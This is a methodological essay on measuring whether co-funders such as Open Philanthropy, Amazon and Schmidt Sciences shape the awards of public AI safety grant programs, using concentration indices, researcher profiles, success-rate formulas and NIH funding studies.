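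Studies of science funding in general suggest what to expect from philanthropic money. Murray combined NSF's spending data with surveys of donations, foundations' tax records and a database of large gifts, and estimated that philanthropy supplied almost 30 percent of research funds at the 50 universities that spent the most. Donors mostly added to fields the government already supported well instead of filling gaps. In *Science, Philanthropy, and American Leadership*, Conn, Cowhey and colleagues (2023) later estimated that philanthropic research funding at American universities and non-profits totaled $21.5 billion in 2021.

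Murray also concluded that philanthropy was more concentrated among universities than federal money was, and that it went disproportionately to the top 10. Her figures give this only limited support. The two spending categories she treats as philanthropic made up 27 percent of research spending in both the top 10 and the next 40, while federal money made up a slightly larger share in the top 10 (63 percent) than in the next 40 (59 percent). Philanthropy may still be more concentrated if universities outside the top 50 receive very little of it, but these percentages don't cover them. One of the two categories also includes overhead costs that universities absorb themselves, so it isn't all philanthropy.

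*Mapping philanthropic support of science* (Shekhtman, Gates and Barabási, 2024) uses a much larger dataset, built from 3.6 million tax forms that American non-profits filed for 2010 to 2019. The dataset contains 926,124 grants, worth $208 billion, to or from organisations involved in science. Institutions that received more money from NSF tended to receive more from philanthropy, and the Gini coefficient for philanthropic funding stayed above 0.8 throughout the decade. That coefficient can't serve as a benchmark for SLES because it describes ten years of funding to thousands of recipients.

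The study's results also depend heavily on whether one counts grants or dollars. *Mapping Philanthropic Support of Science* (2022), an earlier version of the study, reported that the top 200 recipients got 80 percent of NIH and NSF grants but only about a third of philanthropic grants. By that count, philanthropy spreads its support much more widely than government does. Yet the dollar amounts that institutions received from the two sources had nearly the same distribution, which suggests that many of the philanthropic grants outside the top 200 were small.

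Solely public funding is also highly concentrated. Katz and Matter examined NIH research grants from 1985 to 2015 at about 2,700 organisations. In 2010, the top 10 percent of organisations received 78 percent of the money and the bottom 40 percent received 0.6 percent. The top group's share was 50 to 60 times the bottom group's in the decade after 1985, and more than 100 times in the 2000s. Their later article, *Metrics of Inequality* (2019), argues that judging researchers by publications, citations and patents reproduces this inequality, because well-funded institutions produce most of them.

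*Inequalities in the distribution of National Institutes of Health research project grant*, by NIH staff members Lauer and Roychowdhury, found similar concentration in more recent data. The top 10 percent of organisations received about 70 percent of project-grant money, and the bottom half received well under 5 percent. Katz and Matter's figure of 78 percent covers a wider range of grants, so the difference doesn't necessarily mean that concentration has fallen since 2010. For grants to individual laboratories alone, Katz and Matter found 74 percent.

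Both NIH studies leave out applicants who won nothing and concern medicine, where the winners are often medical schools. There is less philanthropic giving to study in computing. In Murray's data, computing, mathematics and the physical sciences together received 4 percent of the largest gifts, compared with 14 percent of federal research money.

If philanthropic and NSF money usually go to mostly the same institutions, a co-funder could strongly influence a program's awards without changing how concentrated they are. Similar index values for SLES and FMitF would therefore not rule out influence by the philanthropies. Also, NSF chose the winners in SLES, whereas the foundations in these studies chose their own grantees.

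Comparing where the awards went might be more informative, because philanthropies and NSF differ in how they distribute money geographically. Shekhtman and colleagues found that 35 percent of philanthropic grants stayed in the donor's home state, compared with about 5 percent if location had made no difference. Even 27 large foundations whose mission is to advance science gave an average of 30 percent of their money to organisations in their own state. Open Philanthropy is based in San Francisco, and Californian universities lead one of the 11 SLES projects and have 3 of the 18 places. That share is unremarkable for a state with so many research universities. Amazon is based in Seattle, but none of the 13 FAI projects of 2022 went to a university in Washington State.

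## Comparing the researchers who receive awards

Two programs can fund the same universities but support very different researchers. In a concentration index, an award to a university's roboticists counts the same as an award to its economists. To see the difference, an analyst needs a *researcher profile*, a record of measurable traits such as career stage, discipline, earlier safety work and earlier funders.

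### Six traits to measure

The analyst should measure each trait as of the call's deadline, because winning an award changes some traits. Someone who won SLES money in 2023 has probably published more on safety since then, partly because of the award.

| Trait | Measure | Main sources | Common problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Career age | Years from PhD to deadline | CVs, university pages | The year of first publication, a common substitute, may come from a namesake's paper |
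| Home discipline | Department of main appointment | University pages | Some researchers have joint appointments |
| Earlier AI safety publications | Share of papers in the previous five years that meet a written definition | Publication databases | Fields disagree about what "safety" means |
| Earlier public grants | Number of grants held as an investigator | NSF's award database, Gateway to Research | Other agencies' grants are missing |
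| Earlier grants from the co-funder | Any grant before the deadline | The co-funder's grant pages | Many entries name only an institution |
| Company ties | Employment, consulting or a company affiliation in the previous five years | Papers, CVs, disclosure statements | Consulting often goes unreported |

Kyriakos Vamvoudakis, who leads Georgia Tech's part of a second-round SLES project, is a useful test case. According to his biography on CPS-VO's *SLES* page, he completed a PhD in electrical engineering in 2011, so his career age at the January 2024 deadline was about 13. His main appointment is in aerospace engineering, and he has a secondary one in electrical and computer engineering. He works on reinforcement learning and control theory, so he could reasonably count as an aerospace engineer, an electrical engineer or a machine learning researcher. The main appointment is probably the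 best basis for the comparison because it is easy to find for almost everyone. The analyst can record the doctoral field as a check.

His earlier grants are harder to count because a search of NSF's database would find his 2018 CAREER award but miss his awards from the Defense Department's Minerva program in 2018 and the Army Research Office in 2019. These omissions would bias the comparison if one program's researchers relied more on military money than the other's.

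Earlier safety publications are the hardest trait to define. A control engineer who proves that a drone won't hit a wall has done safety research in the sense of the SLES call, but many alignment researchers would not count it as AI safety. The analyst should therefore report one figure for work on the safety of any learning system and another for work on misaligned or highly capable AI. UK AISI has some of this information for the Alignment Project because it asked applicants for a link to their publication or career profile and for their team's five most relevant research outputs. But applicants chose those five to make themselves look qualified, so the selection would exaggerate a newcomer's safety record.

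### Matching names

To measure most of these traits, the analyst has to find the same person in several databases, usually by name, and some searches miss people. Open Philanthropy lists a "Tatsunori Hashimo" of Stanford among its alignment grantees, almost certainly a misspelling of Hashimoto, and an exact search for the correct name would not find him. Li and Zhu (2025) presented their SLES project in *Foundations of Safety-Aware Learning in the Wild* as Sharon Li and Jerry Zhu, but they have also published as Yixuan Li and Xiaojin Zhu.

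Other searches treat different people as one. Naira Hovakimyan's SLES project at the University of Illinois includes two researchers called Wang, as Tucker reported for the university. Shenlong Wang is a computer scientist at Illinois, and Xiaofeng Wang is an electrical engineer at the University of South Carolina. Matching on surname and project would merge them, while using surname and initial would credit Xiaofeng Wang with the work of many other people called X. Wang. Co-authors can help identify his papers. He was once a postdoctoral researcher in Hovakimyan's laboratory, so a paper by an X. Wang and Hovakimyan is probably his.

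A little arithmetic shows how these errors affect a comparison. Let p be the true share of researchers with an earlier grant from the co-funder, s the share of those grants that the search finds, and f the share of other researchers to whom it wrongly assigns one. The share that the analyst observes is

sp + f(1 − p)

If s and f are the same for both programs, the observed gap is the true gap multiplied by s − f. With s at 0.8 and f at 0.05, true shares of 25 and 10 percent would appear as about 24 and 12.5 percent. Unequal errors are worse because they can create a gap where none exists. If nobody in either program had such a grant, but f was 2 percent in one and 12 percent in the other because its researchers had more common surnames, the analyst would find a difference of 10 percentage points.

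The portfolios are small enough to check by hand. The analyst should require a second piece of evidence for every match, such as an institution, a co-author or an ORCID number (a unique identifier that researchers can register for). The person checking shouldn't know which program a researcher belongs to, since it is tempting to search harder for links in the co-funded program.

### SLES investigators and their NSF counterparts

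NSF's 2023 announcement named no SLES investigators, but university and project pages identify some of them. Among the leads of three first-round projects and Vamvoudakis, three of the four are engineers who work largely on physical systems. Nikolai Matni, whom Mallon identifies as the lead of one of Pennsylvania's projects, works on robotics and control. Hovakimyan is a professor of mechanical engineering, and Vamvoudakis is in aerospace engineering. The fourth, Li, is a computer scientist.

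Three NSF awards for similar research outside SLES allow a rough comparison. Mario Sznaier, an electrical engineer, leads the project in CPS-VO's *CPS:Medium* entry, which aims to build systems that adapt safely to new situations. The other two awards, also listed on CPS-VO, belong to Fanxin Kong, a computer scientist, and Pierluigi Nuzzo, an electrical engineer. The comparison gives no sign that SLES drew on different disciplines, but it can't rule that out, since it covers only seven people chosen because they were easy to find, some of them through a cyber-physical systems website.

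Career age would be misleading in this sample because Kong and Nuzzo hold CAREER awards, which NSF reserves for faculty who don't yet have tenure. A comparator with many CAREER awards would make SLES seem to favour more senior researchers. Vamvoudakis could appear in both groups, with a career age of about 7 for his CAREER award and 13 for SLES. The analyst should exclude CAREER awards when comparing career age.

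Profiling only the leads would also hide the makeup of the teams. Hovakimyan's team combines mechanical engineering, computer science and electrical engineering, while the ASSET Center, a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, attributes the university's other SLES project to Dinesh Jayaraman and three co-investigators in computer and information science. The main comparison can use leads, but a second one should include all team members and give each project equal weight.

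The participant list for the February 2025 workshop of SLES investigators could supply more names, but it is not limited to awardees. ASSET Center's *NSF Workshop on the Science of Safe AI* explains that the organisers also wanted to broaden the program's scope with themes from AI and machine learning. The list in *Report on NSF Workshop on Science of Safe AI* (2025) accordingly includes NSF staff and a researcher from IBM as well as academics. Counting everyone on it as an awardee would suggest company ties and links to co-funders that SLES may not have had.

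### Established researchers from other fields

The Alignment Project set out to recruit people from outside AI safety, and UK AISI invited applications from researchers who "may have never considered this topic before". But when someone asked whether career changers without much research experience could apply, UK AISI replied that they were less likely to be approved without evidence of successful work in the field. UK AISI seems to have wanted established researchers who would bring methods from other fields.

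Dirk Bergemann of Yale and Stephen Morris of MIT fit that description. Both hold named chairs in economics, and their project applies mechanism and information design, the study of how rules, incentives and information affect behaviour. Part of the project concerns what UK AISI calls "memory design", in which developers influence an AI system's behaviour by deliberately making it remember or forget something, which they could not do with a person. Their expertise is relevant even if neither had published on AI safety before. Their researcher profiles would then show a high career age and few or no safety publications, whereas a beginner's would be low on both, so the analyst should look at the two traits together.

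Discipline alone is a poor measure of who is new to AI safety. Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli, physicists at Stanford, are testing a method to make training more predictable. The method, developed by Silverstein and G. Bruno De Luca, behaves according to a known probability distribution. Silverstein and Ganguli would both count as new by discipline, but Ganguli is on Open Philanthropy's list of alignment grantees, under interpretability, so at most one of them was new to the field.

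John Duchi, who works in statistics and electrical engineering, leads another interdisciplinary project with two professors of management science, according to Stanford MS&E. These examples show that the program funded people from outside computer science, but they aren't a random sample, so they don't show how often it did so. To find out whether the Alignment Project recruited more newcomers than a solely public program, the analyst would have to profile all 60 of its projects and those of AISI's Challenge Fund.

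### Earlier grantees and advisers

Links between awardees and co-funders are likely to attract the most suspicion, so the analyst needs a strict rule for counting them. A link should count only if a co-funder of that program supported the researcher before the deadline, a rule that excludes some of the most visible links.

| Person | Earlier funder | Role in the program | Counts as overlap? |
|---|---|---|---|
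| Surya Ganguli | Open Philanthropy | Alignment Project awardee | No, because Open Philanthropy is not among the program's listed backers |
| Yoshua Bengio | Schmidt Sciences | Founder of the awardee LawZero; adviser to the Alignment Project | Yes, through his organisation |
| Zico Kolter | Schmidt Sciences | Adviser to the Alignment Project | Only if he also has an award |
| Greg Durrett | Open Philanthropy | Discussion leader at the SLES workshop | Only if he also has an SLES award |

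Ganguli's earlier grant came from a co-funder of SLES, not of the Alignment Project. The grant is evidence that several funders interested in AI safety support the same researchers, but not that the Alignment Project's co-funders helped someone they already supported.

Bengio's case is stronger because LawZero, the non-profit he founded, won an award from a program that he also advises. Schmidt Sciences co-funds that program and said at the program's launch that it had already supported his AI safety research (Schmidt Sciences, 2025). Kolter, who heads the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University, is likewise an adviser and a Schmidt Sciences grantee.

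None of the 12 SLES investigators identified so far from university and project pages is on Open Philanthropy's list of 23 alignment grantees. Even if the 12 were a random sample, finding none would be compatible with up to about 22 percent of all SLES investigators being on the list. The list also covers only one set of grants, so some of the 12 may have received other support from Open Philanthropy.

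The date of the list also matters. Good Ventures' *Funding for AI Alignment Projects Working With Deep Learning Systems* is another copy of the list, with one more grantee, Yonatan Belinkov of the Technion, and a total of $16.6 million rather than the $15.7 million in Open Philanthropy's copy. Good Ventures dates the whole grant to April 2022 but changed the amount in May 2025, while Open Philanthropy's copy is marked as last updated in March 2024. Belinkov may therefore have received his money after both SLES deadlines. If he had also won an SLES award, an analyst relying on the 2022 date might wrongly conclude that his Open Philanthropy grant came first.

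A program with many co-funders will also have more awardees who are linked to a funder by chance. According to UK AISI, the Alignment Project's backers include ten companies, philanthropies and investment funds. If each had independently supported 3 percent of the researchers in the field, about 26 percent of researchers would have a link to at least one. Larger teams are also more likely to include an earlier grantee. If 5 percent of researchers are earlier grantees, about 19 percent of four-person teams will include at least one. The analyst should check whether the Challenge Fund's awardees have received grants from the same ten funders, and should compare either lead researchers with lead researchers or teams of similar size.

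### What an overlap can and can't show

A higher rate of overlap in the co-funded program would suggest that its awardees and co-funders belong to the same network. Earlier grantees are more likely to hear about a call, understand what the funders want and know people who can improve a draft. The field is also small, and Schmidt Sciences had funded 27 AI safety projects before the Alignment Project opened, so at least some of those researchers very likely have a connection with the new program.

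Overlap between a co-funder's grantees and a program's awardees doesn't show favouritism, because the awardees might have won anyway. Bengio is one of the best-known AI researchers, and an alignment program would have had reason to fund his organisation without prompting from Schmidt Sciences. Evidence of favouritism would have to come from the selection process, such as a co-funder scoring its own grantees higher than independent reviewers did.

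A co-funder could also affect the awards indirectly, without favouring anyone. AISI assessed whether each team had the expertise and track record to deliver its project. A philanthropy's grant in 2022 could pay for papers that made a researcher a strong candidate in 2025. Even if independent reviewers then chose that researcher on merit, the earlier grant would have contributed to the award.

The Alignment Project's published rules on conflicts of interest are brief. In its answers to applicants, UK AISI said it would consider conflicts from the first review of proposals onwards. It kept its research sponsors off the final assessment panel to avoid "advocacy bias", since the sponsors had helped applicants improve their proposals. Applicants also had to declare any co-funding from other sources. AISI didn't define a conflict of interest in these documents or state whether an adviser's organisation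 may apply. It also didn't explain in its announcement of the awards how it handled LawZero's application.

AISI doesn't mention the advisers scoring proposals, which makes it less likely that Bengio helped judge LawZero's. But an adviser can also benefit their own organisation by helping to choose a program's priorities, even if they recuse themselves from the final vote.

The SLES rules leave a different gap, because the ban on the co-funders' employees did not extend to researchers who held their grants.

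### Matching researchers with similar records

If SLES and its comparator fund different topics, the reason may be that they fund different kinds of people. A study of medical research offers a way to test this. *Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2011) compared investigators of the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, a private funder, with scientists funded by NIH. The institute tolerates early failure and gives its investigators great freedom, while NIH grants had short review cycles and deliverables set in advance. The institute's investigators were unusually accomplished to begin with, so to make the comparison fair, the study used a control group of NIH-funded scientists with similar accomplishments.

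One of its two methods was *propensity-score weighting*. Applied to SLES, the analyst would first estimate e, the probability that a researcher with given traits is in SLES and not in the comparator. Each comparator researcher then gets a weight of

w = e / (1 − e)

and each SLES researcher gets a weight of 1. A comparator researcher who closely resembles the SLES group, with e at 0.75, counts three times, and one with e at 0.25 counts a third of a time. The weighted comparator group then has roughly the same mix of career ages, disciplines and publication records as SLES.

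The other method, *difference-in-differences*, compares how much each group changed after funding. Suppose safety papers rose from 20 to 45 percent of the SLES researchers' output and from 15 to 30 percent of the comparator group's. The estimated effect is (45 − 20) − (30 − 15), or 10 percentage points. The method removes any difference between the groups that stays constant over time, but it assumes that without SLES both groups would have changed by the same amount.

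Azoulay and colleagues found that the institute's investigators produced high-impact papers at a much higher rate than the control group, and that their research moved towards new subjects. The study compared the two funding schemes as a whole, so it isn't evidence that private money produces better research. A government agency could offer the same freedom.

For SLES, it would be most useful to match investigators on career age, discipline and earlier publications, and then compare the topics of their awards. If the difference in topics between the programs disappeared after matching, the programs had probably funded different kinds of people. If it remained, similar people had won money for different work. The analyst should not match on a trait when testing whether the programs differ in it, because matching would remove the difference. Matching on publications could also remove some of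 a co-funder's influence if its earlier grants had funded those publications.

Small numbers limit this method severely. The effective size of a weighted group is (Σw)² / Σw², where w is each researcher's weight. Suppose the comparator has 20 researchers, one with e at 0.9 and the rest at 0.25. The first has a weight of 9 and the others a third each, so the group's effective size is less than three, and the result would depend mostly on one researcher. The larger Cyber-Physical Systems program is therefore a better source of matches than the formal-methods program. With only about 20 SLES projects, it may be best to pair each lead by hand with two or three similar researchers from the Cyber-Physical Systems program before looking at what any of them studied.

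## Separating who applied from who was selected

A list of awards can't show whether two programs differ because different people applied or because reviewers made different choices. An analyst who also knows what the applicants proposed can separate the two.

### How applications and success rates combine

Let *a* be a topic's share of applications, and let R be its relative success rate, which is the success rate of proposals on that topic divided by the success rate of all the others. The topic's share of awards is

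A = aR / (aR + 1 − a)

If R is 1, the topic has the same share of awards as of applications.

Suppose a solely public call and a co-funded one each receive 200 applications and make 20 awards. Interpretability projects receive 20 percent of the awards in the public call and 40 percent in the co-funded one. The table shows two ways this could happen.

| Invented program | Interpretability: awards / applications | Other topics: awards / applications | Success rates |
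|---|---|---|---|
| Solely public | 4 / 40 | 16 / 160 | 10% and 10% |
| Co-funded, with twice the interpretability applications | 8 / 80 | 12 / 120 | 10% and 10% |
| Co-funded, with the same applications | 8 / 40 | 12 / 160 | 20% and 7.5% |

In the last row, interpretability proposals succeed about 2.7 times as often as the others. If they succeeded twice as often, the topic's share of awards would rise to only 33 percent, because each extra award for interpretability leaves one fewer for other topics.

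The two co-funded programs have identical award lists for different reasons. The analyst should look for the cause in the call and in who responded to it for one program, and in the review or final selection for the other.

Applications and success rates can also both change, and another form of the formula shows how much each contributes:

A / (1 − A) = [a / (1 − a)] × R

Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition. If interpretability had 30 percent of the co-funded program's applications, it would need a relative success rate of about 1.6 to win 40 percent of the awards. On the log scale, applications would then account for 55 percent of the difference between the programs and selection for 45 percent.

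The formula also works for institutions and types of researcher. For example, Stanford researchers take part in at least three Alignment Project awards. At the program's average success rate, it would take about 40 applications to win three. Stanford's three awards are therefore unremarkable if it submitted 40 applications, but need an explanation if it submitted six.

### The published figures

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) has published how many applications the two British programs, the Alignment Project and the Systemic AI Safety Grants, received and how many passed each stage.

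| Program | Applications | Shortlisted | Funded | Overall success rate | Success rate after shortlisting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment Project, first round | Over 800, from 466 institutions in 42 countries | 101 | 60 | At most 7.5% | 59% |
| Systemic AI Safety Grants | Over 300 | 82 | 20 | At most 6.7% | 24% |
| SLES, first deadline | None found | – | 11 | Unknown | – |
| FAI, three rounds | None found | – | 34 | Unknown | – |

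The overall success rates of the British programs are similar, but the Alignment Project rejected a larger proportion of its unsuccessful applicants at the first stage (about 94 percent, against 78 percent for the systemic grants). This limited how much its final stage could have changed the mix of topics. If 20 of the 101 shortlisted proposals were on interpretability and all 20 won, they would make up only a third of the 60 awards. In the systemic grants, a topic with a similar share of the shortlist, 16 of 82 proposals, could in principle have won 16 of the 20 awards. The staff who drew up the Alignment Project's shortlist therefore had more room to affect the portfolio than any co-funder that scored proposals later.

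A search in October 2026 found no proposal counts for SLES or FAI. Michael Littman, who directed one of the NSF divisions behind SLES, told Federal News Network that the program had received "some really fantastic proposals", but didn't say how many. The closest substitute is an old figure for a much wider field. NSF (2018) reported that its computing directorate received 8,723 proposals in the 2017 fiscal year and funded 21 percent of them. At that rate, the first 11 SLES projects would have been chosen from about 50 proposals, though a new program on AI safety may well have attracted more.

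For FAI, we have a description of the trend in applications but no figures. Nextgov's *How NSF and Amazon Are Collectively Tackling Artificial Intelligence-Based Bias* (2021) quotes Henry Kautz, the director of the division that ran the program, as saying that the response to the calls had grown and that the award topics had broadened to include language processing, computer vision and criminal justice. NSF made 10 awards in the first round and 11 in the second, so if proposals increased much, the success rate fell.

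Amazon sells language and vision technologies, so it matters why awards on them appeared. More researchers may have proposed such work, or reviewers may have come to favor it more. Kautz's account fits both explanations. NSF could easily check them, and it was evidently tracking demand, because it set the 2021 budget range partly to suit "expected program subscription".

Application totals are also hard to compare across programs, because the programs had different limits on how many proposals one person could join. NSF let each researcher take part in only one SLES proposal per deadline, so someone with a robotics idea and an interpretability idea had to choose one. UK AISI accepted several applications from the same person if the projects were distinct. Its 800 applications may therefore have come from fewer than 800 teams, and people who applied more than once count more heavily in its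 mix of topics.

### When proposals change along the way

The formula assumes that a proposal keeps its topic from application to award, which may not always be true in the Alignment Project. Shortlisted applicants worked with an AISI research sponsor, typically for three weeks, before submitting a full proposal. According to UK AISI, a sponsor might help clarify the scope and objectives, comment on the methods and risks, and adjust the budget. UK AISI later described this help as sharpening each project's execution plan, budget and theory of change (how the research would make AI safer).

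Most of this probably didn't affect the subject of the research. But a better theory of change could alter how a coder labels the project. For example, a proposal on training methods might gain a section on detecting deception and so receive a second label.

Suppose 20 of the 101 shortlisted proposals are on interpretability at first, and the sponsors' advice leads six others to add it. If the final panel has no preference among topics, these 26 proposals should win about 15 of the 60 awards. An analyst with only the original applications would divide 15 awards by 20 proposals for interpretability and 45 awards by 81 proposals for everything else, giving success rates of 75 and 56 percent. The panel would seem to favour interpretability, even though the sponsors' advice caused the difference.

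An analyst who codes both the original and revised versions of each shortlisted proposal can measure separately how the shortlisting, the revision and the final decision changed each topic's share. Shortlisted applicants to AISI's Challenge Fund also worked with sponsors, so comparing the two programs would remove some of the effect of the sponsors' advice, if that advice was similar in both.

SLES had no formal drafting stage, but applicants could revise a rejected proposal and resubmit it. NSF aimed to announce decisions within six months and sent applicants their reviews. Someone turned down after the May 2023 deadline could have had about seven weeks to revise before the January 2024 deadline. The second round's topics may therefore partly reflect what the first round's reviewers liked.

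### What NIH learned from its unfunded applications

The most detailed study of topics and success rates comes from medicine. In *Topic choice contributes to the lower rate of NIH awards*, Hoppe, Litovitz and colleagues (2019) investigated why Black scientists won NIH grants less often than white scientists. They used internal records of 157,549 funded and unfunded applications for NIH's R01 research grant between 2011 and 2015. Of the applications from Black scientists, 10.7 percent were funded, compared with 17.7 percent of those from white scientists.

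Software sorted the applications into 150 topics using their titles, abstracts and specific aims. As a check, the researchers gave samples to subject experts, who reproduced the software's groups 97.6 percent of the time. Success rates ranged from 7.5 percent for a topic on ovaries and fertility to 28.7 percent for one on the sense of smell, against an average of 16.3 percent. For 56 of the topics, the difference from the average was too large to attribute to chance.

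The applicants had also chosen different topics. Eight of the 150 topics accounted for 37.5 percent of the applications from Black scientists, and six of those eight had unusually low success rates.

Hoppe and colleagues then estimated how much topic choice mattered at each stage, after accounting for career stage, earlier grants, publications and institution. Topic choice made little difference to whether a panel discussed an application. Among the applications that panels did discuss, accounting for topic choice reduced the gap in the chance of an award from 3.2 to 2.5 percentage points, about a fifth. So part of what looked like a difference in how NIH treated two groups came from what each group had proposed. Similarly, if economists had a lower success rate than computer scientists in the Alignment Project, it might be because reviewers were less interested in economics, or because economists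 applied with topics that do badly whoever proposes them.

Hoppe and colleagues thought reviewers probably preferred some topics to others. Lauer, Doyle and colleagues (2021) reached a different conclusion from the same data in *Associations of topic-specific peer review outcomes and institute and center award rates*. (Lauer also co-wrote the Hoppe study.) NIH assigns each application to one of 24 grant-making institutes and centres, each of which in effect runs a separate competition. Success rates varied from about 6 percent at some institutes to more than 15 percent at the National Eye Institute.

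The new analysis kept only the 96,697 applications that NIH was reviewing for the first time. It compared applications on the 15 topics that accounted for half of those from Black scientists with applications on all other topics. Reviewers discussed 47 percent of the first group and 46 percent of the second, and the median scores were 40 and 39 on a scale from 10 (best) to 90. In the first group, 8.2 percent of applications won funding, compared with 8.8 percent in the second, but this difference disappeared once the analysis accounted for each institute's success rate.

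This doesn't show that NIH's reviewers had no preferences about topics in general, because the study focused on topics popular with Black applicants. Lauer and colleagues also predicted each topic's success rate from the institutes that received its applications. The correlation between predicted and actual rates was 0.62, so the institutes account for roughly 40 percent of the variation between topics. Reviewers' preferences, the quality of the proposals and chance could all have contributed to the rest.

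The AI safety programs also contain separate competitions. NSF planned up to five Foundation awards and four Synergy awards at each SLES deadline. Suppose it received 25 Foundation proposals and 80 Synergy proposals and made all nine awards, for success rates of 20 and 5 percent. If interpretability accounted for 5 of the Foundation proposals and 40 of the Synergy ones, and reviewers favored no topic, it would be expected to win three awards from 45 proposals, or 6.7 percent. The other topics would be expected to win six from 60, or 10 percent. Interpretability would do worse only because most of its proposals were in the more competitive class. The analyst should therefore calculate success rates within each class, so that this difference isn't mistaken for a preference. In the Alignment Project, non-profits and companies need separate rates because UK AISI offered grants to non-profits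 and venture capital to companies.

### Using declined proposals and review scores

If NSF or AISI shared its proposals and their ratings, an analyst could find the stage at which a topic's share rose or fell. Coders would label every proposal by topic without knowing whether it was funded. The analyst would then compare the topic's share of all applications, of highly rated proposals and of awards.

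An increase between applications and high ratings would be the hardest to interpret. Reviewers might favour the topic, or its proposals might be better, and the scores can't separate these explanations because a reviewer's tastes can affect the score. Hoppe and colleagues used citations of the resulting papers as an independent measure of quality. The topics with the lowest success rates produced more influential papers than those with the highest, which seems to suggest reviewers were undervaluing them. But the comparison could include only funded projects. A topic with an 8 percent success rate may get money only for its best proposals, and these could do well even if its average proposal was weak. A better test would be to ask new reviewers, who don't know about the co-funder, to rate a sample of funded and declined proposals.

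If the topic's share grew between the ratings and the awards, the final decision would be responsible. The best place to check is near the funding line, where proposals have nearly the same scores and officials have the most discretion. Hoppe and colleagues made this comparison for applications ranked between the 15th and 24th percentiles, just outside the range that NIH normally funded. NIH funded 25.2 percent of the applications from Black scientists and 26.6 percent of those from white scientists. A gap that small could easily be due to chance, so the final decisions don't seem to have contributed to the disparity.

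In SLES, the analyst could check whether, among the proposals closest to the line, those on subjects important to Open Philanthropy won more often. The difficulty, again, is the small number of proposals. Suppose 20 proposals from the two deadlines were close to the line and 10 of them won. Even if 6 of the 8 proposals on the favoured subjects won, against 4 of the other 12, the p-value would be 0.17. The Alignment Project's shortlist had 60 winners and 41 losers, so it would allow a somewhat larger comparison. If any co-funders scored proposals, the analyst could also check whether the results followed their scores or the independent panel's when the two disagreed.

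Proposals near the line can also be used to measure how an award affects a researcher's later work. Researchers who narrowly won and those who narrowly lost should be similar in most ways, including some that a CV doesn't show, so the narrow losers would make a better control group than researchers matched on their publications. This method is called *regression discontinuity*.

Access to all the applications would help most with the question of who applied. In the invented example above, interpretability received 8 of 20 awards in the co-funded program and 4 of 20 in the public call, a difference that chance could easily produce (p = 0.30). If the co-funded program had received twice as many interpretability applications, the full files would show 80 of 200 against 40 of 200, a difference that chance would be very unlikely to produce (p < 0.001). If interpretability applications had instead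 succeeded more often, the evidence would be weaker. Within the co-funded program, 8 of 40 interpretability applications would have won awards, compared with 12 of 160 others (p = 0.03). But to show that their relative success rate was higher there than in the public call, the analyst would also have to allow for chance in that call's 20 awards, which raises p to about 0.15.

The files would still omit everyone who chose not to apply. For FAI's first round, NSF required a letter of intent by 10 May 2019, more than six weeks before full proposals were due. Comparing the letters with the proposals would show which researchers dropped out, but not whether Amazon's involvement was the reason. It would also miss anyone who had ruled out the program from the start, so only a survey of researchers in the field could estimate how many people were deterred by Amazon's involvement.

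### What confidentiality permits

NSF keeps reviews confidential, but it sends applicants the reviews of their own proposals without the reviewers' names. An outside analyst could therefore ask applicants to share their proposals and reviews. Those who agreed would probably be unrepresentative, since people who feel the panel treated them unfairly have more reason to take part. This approach would provide less information about the Alignment Project, because UK AISI gave no individual feedback to unsuccessful applicants.

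NSF could also commission the analysis. The privacy notice in the SLES call allows NSF to disclose proposal information to outside researchers "as necessary to complete assigned work". The researchers would see the files and publish only aggregate results.

A simpler step would be for each program to publish a table with the number of applications, shortlisted proposals and awards for each broad topic, along with the median score. NSF's annual report on merit review already gives success rates by division and by group of applicants (NSF, 2016). NSF also published estimates of how many proposals several individual calls would receive when it planned a survey about fieldwork (NSF, 2023). For FAI, NSF agreed to give Amazon the number of proposals in each rating category, so it evidently doesn't consider that number too sensitive to share outside the agency.

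The table should show each class of award separately. *Systemic racial disparities in funding rates at the National Science Foundation* found that the gap in funding rates between white applicants and most other groups was wider for research awards than in NSF's overall figures, where higher success rates for other kinds of award hid part of it.

The table should also include proposals that NSF returned without review. NSF's funding rate excludes them because it divides awards by proposals "competitively reviewed". If exploratory interpretability proposals often failed the SLES check for a safety plan and a validation section, the standard funding rate would make the topic look more successful than it was.

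Small counts could identify declined applicants. If a table showed three proposals and two awards on an obscure topic, colleagues could work out whose proposal was declined. To avoid this, Lauer and colleagues left out institutes where a count was 11 or lower and released the underlying data without names. For SLES and FAI, the same limit should apply to the number of declined proposals, because the winners are already public and anyone could subtract them from the total. If SLES received only about 100 proposals, many of the narrower topics would fall below the limit, and NSF would have to combine them or pool the two deadlines. AISI has more than 700 declined applications to the Alignment Project, enough to publish a fairly detailed table.

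## Separating the co-funder's influence from timing, extra money and prior agreement

An analyst who had every proposal and score could find where a difference in awards arose, but not whether the co-funder caused it. A co-funded program may run at a different time from its comparator, and it may have more money than the agency would have spent alone. Its co-funders also chose to join, usually because they already liked what the agency was planning. Each of these can change the awards even if the co-funder asks for nothing.

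### Timing

If SLES funded more work on language models in 2023 than FMitF, NSF's formal-methods program, the reason may be that SLES applicants had more time to take an interest in them after OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of November 2022. FMitF proposals were due in February 2023, before GPT-4 came out in March. NSF posted the SLES call on 27 February, and the first proposals were due three months later.

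The usual remedy is difference-in-differences, which works for programs as well as for researchers. Let C₀ and C₁ be a topic's share of awards in the co-funded program before and after the co-funder joined, and let G₀ and G₁ be its share in the comparator at the same times. The estimated effect is

(C₁ − C₀) − (G₁ − G₀)

Anything that raised both shares equally, as ChatGPT might have done, cancels out.

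Analysts usually check the assumption that both shares would otherwise have changed equally by looking at whether they changed similarly in earlier years. The assumption could easily fail for SLES and FMitF. Proving anything about a large language model is hard, so ChatGPT probably changed the proposals of formal-methods specialists more slowly than those of other AI researchers.

A bigger obstacle is that SLES has no C₀, because the philanthropies were partners from the start. It has also had no later round without them. The trade news site Potomac Officers Club described the January 2024 deadline as the "second and final" one, and NSF has archived the program. Amazon took part in all three FAI rounds. The Alignment Project's second round, which UK AISI announced for the summer of 2026, is no longer likely to open that year. If any of these programs returned without its co-funders, an analyst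 could reverse the calculation and measure what changed when they left.

For now, a simpler check on timing is to compare awards from the second SLES round with those from FMitF's 2024 round. The SLES deadline fell five weeks before FMitF's, and by then applicants to both programs had had more than a year to respond to ChatGPT. Timing would be the likely cause if SLES had a larger share of language-model projects than FMitF in the first round but not in the second, and a poor explanation if the gap persisted. Each program probably made only about nine awards in the second round, so the check could detect only a very large gap.

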